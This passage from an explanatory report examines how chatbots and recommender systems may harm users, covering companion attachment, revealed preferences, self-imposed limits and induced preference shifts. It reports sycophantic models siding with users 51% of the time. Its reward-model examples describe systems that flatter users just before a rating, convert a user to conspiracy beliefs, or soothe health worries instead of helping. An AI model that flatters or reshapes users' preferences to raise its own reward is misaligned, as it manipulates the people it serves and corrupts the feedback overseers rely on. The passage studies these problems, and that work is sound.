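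In these studies, lasting harm to well-being appears mainly where people chose how much to use the chatbot. Such harm may take a year of heavy use to develop, which no trial here has tested. The people who chose heavy use might also have had a worse year without it. The studies also drew on different populations. Only 4% of participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had been using AI daily for company or emotional support, whereas Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had already used Character.AI for more than a month.

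### Flattering advice

A chatbot's bad advice can also harm someone's relationships, even if the person feels no lonelier. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

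Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a flattering or non-flattering model for eight turns. Participants in all three then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

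After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering model felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The published margins of error imply effects of very roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. Those are much larger than the effect of leaving Facebook for five weeks, but Cheng and colleagues asked about the quarrel immediately after the conversation and did not check whether participants apologised later. The imagined quarrels produced larger differences, and the results did not depend on whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system.

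One likely reason is that the flattering model less often mentioned the other person or considered that person's point of view, a difference Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in the study's 2025 preprint.

These experiments had no group that received no advice, so the differences between groups combine the effects of flattery and candid advice. If people given no advice would have been just as reluctant to apologise as the flattered group, then the flattering model didn't make people more stubborn, and the candid model made them more willing to apologise. An evaluator who compares flattery with candid advice can still count the difference as harm, but these experiments don't show whether flattery is worse than no advice.

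Reluctance to apologise is also an unusual kind of harm, because much of the loss may fall on the other person. The user is at risk too, since some quarrels that an apology would have ended will end a friendship instead. But sometimes a user is better off being less willing to apologise. Tonya, for example, whom Irving manipulates into staying away from an abusive partner, has good reason not to make up. Cheng and colleagues avoided such cases by asking participants for fairly minor conflicts, but in the live conversations no outside judge decided whether the participant had been at fault.

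Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. The version that left people less willing to make peace would therefore do better on ratings and return visits. Something similar happened to the user with the old friend, who gave nearly every reply a thumbs-up.

### Whether attachment is a harm

Suppose a woman with a severe chronic illness has not left her flat for two years. A carer comes for half an hour each morning, and her brother phones on Sundays. She talks to a chatbot for three hours a day, enjoys it more than anything else she does, and dreads losing it.

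She would probably score high for emotional dependence. But a high score shows only that she needs the chatbot, and she needs the carer too. Nobody would say that the carer harms her by being hard to replace. The outcomes in the trials therefore have to be judged separately:

| Outcome | For most users | For the housebound woman |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting loneliness | A harm in itself | The chatbot may reduce it |
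| Less time with people | A risk factor, or a harm on theories that list friendship as a good | Little to lose, but each hour matters more |
| Emotional dependence | A risk factor | A greater risk, because she has no substitute |
| Problematic use | A harm once it costs sleep, work or money | Three hours a day may cost her nothing |
| Brief sadness when a conversation ends | Usually a hurt | The same |
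| Thinking of the chatbot as a friend | Neutral, unless it leads to misplaced trust | Neutral on the same condition |
| Less willingness to repair a quarrel | A risk factor, and perhaps a loss for someone else | Serious if the quarrel is with her brother |

Displacement, the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues propose, can occur only if the user would otherwise have had human contact. If she would otherwise watch television alone, the evidence from De Freitas and colleagues suggests that the chatbot makes her less lonely, at least for a while. Li's experiment suggests that the chatbot may be worse for her than a volunteer who texts her every day. A council that cancelled its visiting scheme because residents now had chatbots would have deprived her of a volunteer, but the company that makes the chatbot did not.

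Theories of well-being disagree about how good her situation is. A hedonist will count the three hours she enjoyed. Someone who lists friendship as a good may reply that a friend has to care about her, so the conversations give her pleasure and perhaps comfort, but not friendship. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found a similar gap among 467 people who used AI socially. Those with closer bonds to the AI were much more likely to say that their need for closeness and care was being met, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness in general.

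A user's attachment also gives the company power over her. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. After the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o, and the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Some users wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

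People who post on such forums are probably more attached than most, and their posts can't establish a diagnosis. Still, the updates show how attachment can lead to harm without any manipulation in the conversations. De Freitas says that "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it exposes them to emotional harm from the company's decisions. A bad update might make a user with a busy social life miserable for a weekend, while the housebound woman could lose most of her companionship overnight, which on Feinberg's account would set back one of her interests.

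An evaluator would learn more by following her over time than from a single dependence score. If she still dreads losing the chatbot but enjoys it less each month, she begins to resemble the participants whose wanting rose as their liking fell. It would also help to know how she copes with a week's outage and whether the chatbot tries to make her feel guilty when she says goodnight. Trying to make her feel guilty would be a process harm even if she were happy to stay.

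The housebound woman's contact with her brother needs separate attention. Interviewees in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of people in romantic relationships with AI companions, valued a companion that was always available and spared them the guilt of burdening friends or family. She may feel the same relief, and her brother may be glad that she sounds happier on Sundays. But if she starts ignoring his calls because the chatbot is easier company, she loses some of the little human contact she has, even if her loneliness score stays the same.

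## Harm as getting less of what one wants

The housebound woman wants her three hours a day with the chatbot, so some people would say that it is not harming her. On their view, a product harms people if it leaves them with less of what they want, and the best evidence of what they want is what they choose. Measuring harm this way does not require anyone to list what is good for people or decide how much an evening's mood matters.

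Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. If someone could have had tea but took coffee, the method infers that they prefer coffee. A user who scrolled until midnight could have closed the app after any video, so each further video counts as evidence that they preferred to keep watching. One advantage of this method is that people give up time or money for what they choose, but give up almost nothing when they answer a survey. Another is that evaluators don't impose their own views about how the user should spend an evening.

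### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. Their model assumes that the platform wants to make its users happy but sees only what they do, so none of the problems in the model come from greed.

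Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Only benefits to the reflective self count as benefits to the user. Four numbers describe a session:

- $\bar v$, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
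- $q$, the probability after each item that the reflective self wants more.
- $p$, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.
- $W$, the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which bring no benefit and cost $W$ each. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are therefore

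$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $E[S]$ would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both figures are zero.

Take a feed with $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.9$, and then change it in different ways:

| Feed | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is moreish ($p = 0$) | 10 | 20 |
| Interest lasts longer ($q = 0.95$, $p = 0$) | 20 | 40 |
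| Items are moreish ($p \approx 0.91$) | 20 | 10 |
| Items are more moreish ($p \approx 0.95$) | 30 | 0 |
| Items are slightly more moreish than that | 0 | 0 |

A company that tested the feeds in the second and third rows would see session length double in both cases, so it couldn't tell from session length which change doubled what users got out of the feed and which halved it. If it kept making the feed more moreish, engagement would climb until users gained nothing, and then they would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

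Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping videos may also be better. If the value of each item rose steadily by up to one unit as $p$ went from 0 towards 1, the user in this example would do best at a $p$ of about 0.68, with a net value of nearly 25. Engagement would keep rising until $p$ reached about 0.97, where the net value would be back to zero.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when nobody is hooked. A good repair video might be worth 5 units and leave a viewer wanting, on average, one more like it, for a total of 2 videos and a net value of 8. A padded series might be worth only 1.5 units an episode but take ten episodes to cover its subject. It would have five times the engagement but a net value of only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content in this model differs from the best content, it is either more moreish or, like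 the padded series, longer-lasting and less valuable.

The model rests on an assumption that favors platforms: the reflective self knows what an average session is worth and stays away if the value is negative. Nobody who opens the app can therefore expect to end up worse off than without it, and the harm in the third row is a loss compared with a better feed rather than with no feed. Users could be worse off on average than without the app only if they misjudged how long they would stay or arrived without deciding to, for example through a video embedded in a friend's message.

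### What clicks and ratings leave out

Users can also miss out on what they want without a lapse of self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Most users like popular items and dislike niche ones, but a small minority would love the niche ones. If the minority is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item.

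Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and stops showing the niche items if the user's choices suggest indifference. For a platform that values the next visit 99% as much as the present one, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. The effect on utility is so much larger because a click adds the same amount to engagement whether the item was barely better than closing the app or the best film the user saw all year. When shown two popular items, users in the example already pick something 84% of the time, so even a perfect recommendation can raise that by only 16 percentage points.

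All of that gain goes to the minority, since everyone else is best off with popular items. It is also debatable whether a platform harms film lovers by never showing them a film they would have loved. As in the example of Batman's golf clubs, the answer depends on whether they had a claim to the film.

Newer models separate what tempts people from what benefits them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each option an enrichment $u$, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation $v$, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

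$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula with a larger $\lambda$, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. But temptation can still affect ratings.

In the invented example below, $\lambda$ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, which are typical values in their simulations.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
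|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | 7.25 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Gambling on another site | 1 | 7 | 5.50 | – |
| Studying for an exam | 8 | 3 | 4.25 | – |

In one example, a user will gamble unless something on the platform appeals more. A recommender that goes by ratings offers a documentary, but the user ignores it and gambles, for an enrichment of 1. A recommender that goes by clicks offers cat videos, for an enrichment of 2. Offering a science show would have given an enrichment of 6. If cat videos were offered alongside it, the user would pick them and get only 2.

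Recommending the science show to a student who should be revising is a mistake, because it replaces revision worth 8 with a show worth 6. The best recommendation is the documentary, because it is too dull to keep the student from revising. A platform therefore can't tell which recommendation serves a user without knowing what the user would otherwise do.

Anwar and colleagues found that a recommender built on these principles beat those based on clicks or ratings, both with invented users and with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were choosing between, so the researchers had to simulate the choices, and they assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The researchers think the method suits YouTube or Netflix better than X, where seeing a post and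 consuming it are nearly the same thing.

Simulations can count the people harmed, which a randomised trial can't. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated people choosing leisure trips with and without recommendations. Ordinary recommendations raised the average benefit of a trip but left about 38% of people worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. Withholding suggestions likely to disappoint after accounting for the journey cut the share harmed by roughly 30%. However, the travellers were synthetic, and nobody has checked their behaviour against that of real travellers.

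### Asking people about their feeds

Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they want what a feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the tweets together and asked questions about each one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

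People slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking had picked, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so what people did differed from what they said they wanted mainly for political tweets. These results support a narrower complaint than the claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want.

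Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by their own answers. The tweets in the new timeline expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisan hostility. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The re-ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

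In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, instead of asking them about posts. They compared the answers with the posts in each person's feeds. Posts from accounts people followed reflected their values. But the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that went against those values, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

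Replies seem to explain much of the mismatch. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from likes. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait. He said that X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the study's 2024 data come from a feed that X has since changed.

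Someone who argues with posts every day may hate the arguments, enjoy them, or think that somebody ought to answer the posts. A person can value tolerance and still want to see intolerant posts in order to oppose them. A clash between a post and a person's values is therefore weaker evidence of frustrated preferences than the direct answers Milli and colleagues collected. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found a milder mismatch when people chose the values they wanted in their feeds. The resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, not opposed to it.

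### Limits that people set for themselves

Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so researchers have also looked for choices that show what people want on reflection. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults an app that recorded their phone use. Some could also use it to set a daily time limit for any other app. A limit usually blocked the app once the time was up, and changes took effect only the next day, so a user who wanted more time at night couldn't raise that day's limit.

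Limits on app use were optional, but 78% of people set limits that restricted them, and they kept using the limits into the last weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to limits cut the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

The researchers' main estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, is larger because it includes habit. For three weeks, they paid another group $2.50 for each hour that participants cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 19 minutes lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that, so using an app now makes people want it more later. With habit included, the researchers' model predicts that removing self-control problems would eventually cut use by 48 minutes a day.

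That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how demand and habits work. The participants answered advertisements for the study early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits to match their ideal use. Many people offered the same tool without that help would probably ignore it. But the estimate is conservative because it assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely.

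Even if the 31% figure is right, the apps aren't necessarily bad for people on the whole. In the two-selves example, a user who wanted 10 items and watched 14.5 would have spent 31% of the session on unwanted items. The session would still be worth 15.5 units, compared with 20 if the user had stopped at 10 items.

Researchers can also ask people how much of their time on a platform they regret. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the gap between the amount people wanted to watch and the amount they did watch equals $p/(1-p)$, so a survey of regret could reveal how moreish a platform is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to eliminate regret, because people also have no regret if they never use the platform, and where gripping content is also good, the best feed for users will leave them with some regret.

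Regret also doesn't show that people failed to foresee how much they would use the app. People in the comparison group of the phone experiment underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or 4%. But setting limits made people less likely to report using their phones mindlessly or for longer than they intended, so these complaints do seem to change with use.

### The price of leaving, alone or together

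Economists often value a free product by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave for four weeks, and the average Instagram user wanted $47. By this measure, both apps bring their users substantial benefits.

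The researchers then asked what it would be worth to have all the participating students at the same university leave together. This time, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for it. On average, users would have paid $24 to get everyone off TikTok and $6 to get everyone off Instagram.

These answers are consistent if being left out is unpleasant. Let $u(1,X)$ be a person's utility from using a free app that a share $X$ of others use, and $u(0,X)$ the utility of going without it while they use it. The usual valuation is $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$. The value of the app's existence is $u(1,X) - u(0,0)$, which compares using it with a world in which nobody does. For TikTok these average $55 and −$24. Compared with a world in which nobody uses TikTok, the average student is therefore $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off as the only one without it.

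Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and even people with perfect self-control can fall into it. The most common reason students gave for staying on an app they wished did not exist was fear of missing out. Companies can profit from that fear by making non-users more conspicuous. For example, Apple's iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones, which may increase iPhone sales without improving the phones.

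Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen to leave the apps. They also knew that the mass deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of students at their university signed up. Those asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45%. Students who put the chance higher disliked the apps more, so doubt about the deactivation probably made the study understate students' dislike. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so general hostility to technology doesn't explain the result.

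### One student, six verdicts

An invented student shows how far these measures can disagree about the same person.

| Measure | What the student does or says | Apparent verdict on TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Watches for two and a half hours a day | Wants all of it |
| Ratings of posts | Wants to see more videos like most of these | Wants most of it |
| Self-imposed limit | Caps use at 100 minutes | Wants two-thirds of it |
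| Regret | Wishes most evenings had ended earlier | Wants less of it |
| Price of leaving alone | Asks for $55 | Wants to keep it |
| Price of everyone leaving | Would pay $24 | Wants it gone |

The student's answers don't conflict, because the measures compare TikTok with different alternatives: closing the app after this video, a shorter evening, a month as the only one without it, or a campus where nobody has it. An evaluator who wants to know whether the ranking frustrates the student's preferences should look at the ratings, the limit and the regrets. The two prices concern the whole product, including friends' use of it. None of the six measures isolates manipulation, since the student could give all the same answers about a feed full of good videos that everyone else is watching.

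The payment a student would ask for to quit the app while others stay on it is also hard to interpret if the student has a self-control problem. Someone who can't stop scrolling may ask for more than someone who enjoys the app in moderation, and the larger sum would be counted as a larger benefit in a standard valuation.

### The case against overriding choice

Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective self's point of view as an assumption, and a critic can ask why it should take priority. People have less information when they make a plan than when they later choose whether to follow it. A tourist who meant to spend an hour in a museum and stayed for four has probably learned that the museum was better than expected. Perhaps the midnight user learned the same about the videos. If so, an evaluator who treats every broken plan as harm is imposing a preference for self-discipline that the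 user may not share.

One reply is to look at how people choose to restrict themselves. Hardly anyone would pay a museum to make them leave after an hour, but the participants in the phone experiment gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. They set the limits themselves and kept them for months, so a company that offers such a tool isn't imposing someone else's view of how they should spend their time. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) recommends policies of this kind, which help people follow their own long-run preferences.

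Stated wishes can be aspirational, too. One of the three researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched after four months. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, which suggests a real wish to see the film, not just a wish to be the sort of person who watches it, even though easier options had kept winning out. That doesn't make the film the right recommendation for someone who is tired on a weeknight. Anwar and colleagues would suggest something a little less worthy that the person would actually watch.

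People may also say what sounds respectable. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first, but some of their answers reflected views about what other people ought to see. Someone who thinks a good feed should carry more foreign news is expressing an opinion about society, and may lose nothing personally when the feed shows football. Questions about particular posts, like those Milli and colleagues asked, are less prone to this problem, and choices with money at stake are even less prone to it.

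It is harder to help people in a collective trap without overriding anyone's preferences. A personal time limit doesn't help the student whose friends are all still on TikTok, and a rule for everyone would also restrict people who like the app. Instagram users would, on average, pay to get rid of it, but only 46% would pay anything, so those who want it gone must value its removal more, in dollars, than the rest value keeping it. A ban would satisfy the average preference but would go against the wishes of the majority or do nothing for them.

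All these replies use a person's wishes to correct their choices, which works only if the wishes are sound. None of these measures would find harm to the user who bought the camera, because that user chose it, approved of nearly all the chatbot's replies, regrets nothing and would not have set a limit. If two months of conversation with the chatbot produced those wishes, each measure would count the chatbot's influence as the user's satisfaction.

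## When the system changes what people want

Suppose a user joins a video app to watch history documentaries. The app earns more from clips of celebrities quarrelling, so it slips in a few, then more. A year later, the user finds documentaries slow, watches quarrels every evening and is content. At the start, the user would have rated an evening of documentaries 8 out of 10 and an evening of quarrels 2. Now the ratings would be 3 and 9. The user's evenings have improved from 8 to 9 if each is rated by the user's tastes at the time, but have fallen from 8 to 2 if both are rated by the user's original tastes.

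Another person asks a music service to help them learn to love classical music. The service starts with film scores and works up to symphonies. The listener rates pop 8 and classical 2 at the start, and 3 and 9 a year later. These are the same numbers as for the video app, yet hardly anyone would say that the music service harmed the listener. A rule based only on ratings has to treat the two cases alike. Both count as harm if the rule uses the earlier ratings, and neither does if it uses the later ones.

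### Adaptive preferences and changing selves

A related problem is what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. In the fable, the fox can't reach the grapes, so it decides they are sour. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take people's wishes about work or care at face value where inequality has shaped them. The video user's tastes may be adaptive too. As the feed offers fewer documentaries, learning to like videos of quarrels becomes the easiest way to enjoy it.

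*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) summarises the philosopher Ben Colburn's way of separating bad adaptation from good. On his view, hidden shaping of preferences interferes with autonomy because people who didn't notice the process can't correctly understand why they want what they want. Manipulation and induced addiction fail this test of understanding, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character pass it. The classical listener passes easily and the video user probably fails, but so does anyone who loves certain songs because they were playing at home in early childhood. An unnoticed cause is therefore a reason to look more closely at a change, but it doesn't prove that the change was harmful.

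In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should choose when the choice will change what they value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises his answer as a weighted combination of the values of past, present and expected future selves. If the video user's earlier and later selves count equally, documentaries and quarrels tie at 5.5. If the earlier self gets 60% of the weight, documentaries score 6.0 and quarrels 4.8. With the same weights, however, the music service would have to refuse the listener's request. To avoid that, the weight on the later self would have to depend on how that self came about.

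Pettigrew's rule is for people choosing for themselves. A company that applied it on a user's behalf could justify changing the user's preferences by counting the preferences it had created. But ignoring later selves can also leave people worse off. In simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, tying AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences lowered the population's utility, though systems that updated their models of users quickly might avoid some of the loss.

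### Predicting how a new feed will change tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. Their model represents a user's tastes at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and an item as another list $x_t$. The item's value to the user is $x_t \cdot u_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries.

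Nobody can observe $u_t$, so the researchers assume that the better an item fits a user's tastes, the more likely the user is to pick it. They then train a neural network on records of what past feeds offered and what people picked. The network estimates a user's current tastes from their history and uses the estimate to predict their next pick. To forecast the effect of an untested feed, the software selects the items that feed would show, draws a simulated pick from the network, adds both to the history and repeats. The researchers also describe how to estimate a long-time user's initial tastes from their record, and then how those tastes would have developed under a different feed.

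A forecast doesn't say whether a change is bad. Instead of defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and flag whatever departs far from them. One safe shift is no change at all, so that the user keeps their initial tastes. The other is the "natural" shift, which they define as the way tastes would develop under a feed that offers items at random. Their measure of the distance from a safe shift is

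$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new feed, $u_t$ is the user's tastes under that feed, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what those tastes would have been under the safe shift. $D$ is large when people value what they pick much more than they otherwise would have. If the safe shift is no change, an evening of quarrels that the video user now rates 9 and would once have rated 2 adds 7.

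The researchers penalised such departures by training a feed on the sum of three scores for the items people pick: their value by current, initial and natural tastes. They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. These users drifted towards tastes that the feed made easy to satisfy. Their choices became more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a feed could score higher by moving them there. One kind of feed was optimised only for the next pick, and the other used reinforcement learning to plan over the whole run.

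| Feed | Value by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next pick only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next pick only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term feed did best when judged by users' current tastes and worst on the other two measures. It pushed users into one small region of the circle, and by the tastes they would naturally have had, what they picked was worse than nothing. The penalty reversed that but reduced the value by current tastes by 30%. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though a company whose revenue depended on that value might disagree. The improvement on the other two measures is also partly built in, since the penalised feeds were trained on those same scores. The result shows that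 software can reduce the shifts it is trained to reduce, but it doesn't show that the users were better off.

The table shows results for feeds trained directly on the simulated users and scored by those users' true tastes. A company would have only the network's estimates, which overrated the worst feed. Judged by natural tastes, the unpenalised long-term feed scored 2.05 on the network's estimates, but its true score was −1.09. The network still ranked the penalised feed higher, and a penalised feed trained only on users simulated by the network did nearly as well as the one in the table. So the method looks more useful for comparing two feeds than for declaring one of them safe. All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers deliberately built a setting in which changing users' tastes is rewarded.

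The penalty would also discourage the service from helping the classical listener develop a taste for classical music. This listener initially prefers pop and would probably still prefer it after hearing random songs, so the service would be penalised for each symphony it led them to enjoy.

### A model in which the reward changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, look for an objective that would handle both cases. Programmers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the software finds the world in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$ as the world moves to a new state $s'$. The reward function $R$ never changes. In the new model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, it can. The model adds $\theta$, which stands for everything in the person's mind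 that affects how they judge events, including tastes, beliefs and moods. An action now changes both the world and the person, with probability

$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. The same event therefore has as many scores as the person has possible states of mind, and the model alone doesn't specify which of them to use.

One of their examples has two possible actions and two states of mind. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot can answer a user plainly or with flattery. Flattery makes the user elated for the next exchange, while a plain answer returns them to their ordinary mood. In the ordinary mood, the user scores a plain answer 5 and flattery 0. In the elated mood, everything seems better, so the user scores a plain answer 25 and flattery 20. The user starts in the ordinary mood, and there are two exchanges.

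| Plan | Scored in the mood of the moment | Scored in the ordinary mood | Scored in the elated mood | Scored in the mood at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Flattery, plain | 0 + 25 = 25 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Flattery, flattery | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Plain, flattery | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |

In either mood, the user thinks two plain answers make the best conversation. But a chatbot that maximises the scores it collects during the conversation will open with flattery, because that raises the next score to 25. If it instead asks the user to rate the whole conversation at the end, it scores highest by answering plainly and then flattering the user just before asking.

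A hedonist could defend the flattery by arguing that the elated user is better off if 25 really means five times as much enjoyment as 5. This works only if the numbers for the two moods are on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues doubt. They would rather respect the one judgement the user makes in both moods.

### Eight objectives

A person usually judges what a system does differently in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of these judgements count, and find the best policy under each in several small examples. In one, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who scores being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit,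 a man called Derek longs to be a poet but is miserable once he lives as one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
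| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, if the system leaves his mind to develop as it would have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
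| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The first six can all reward influence that looks wrong. Real-time reward resembles the objective of a long-term recommender that counts clicks as they come. Over three steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100, or 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. Over two steps, converting him earns less than leaving him alone. More generally, Carroll and colleagues consider people who have two possible states of mind and can't go back once the system has changed them. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if it raises the average reward in the long run.

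Final reward gives the system even more freedom to change what people want, because it ignores whatever the person objected to along the way. Chatbot developers do something close to this when they have raters judge an answer after reading it. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. If the assistant aims at her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than changing her diet. She would then end up truly satisfied while eating badly.

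Judging everything by the initial self seems to remove the motive for changing anyone. This protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer and later loses interest, the system will pull him back in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's wishes at the first session could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Derek's case shows a different fault, because his ambition is best satisfied by a life he will hate, at −10 a step, and his initial self doesn't have to live it. The natural shifts objective allows for growth, but it pushes Derek as well, because he would have kept longing to be a poet if left alone.

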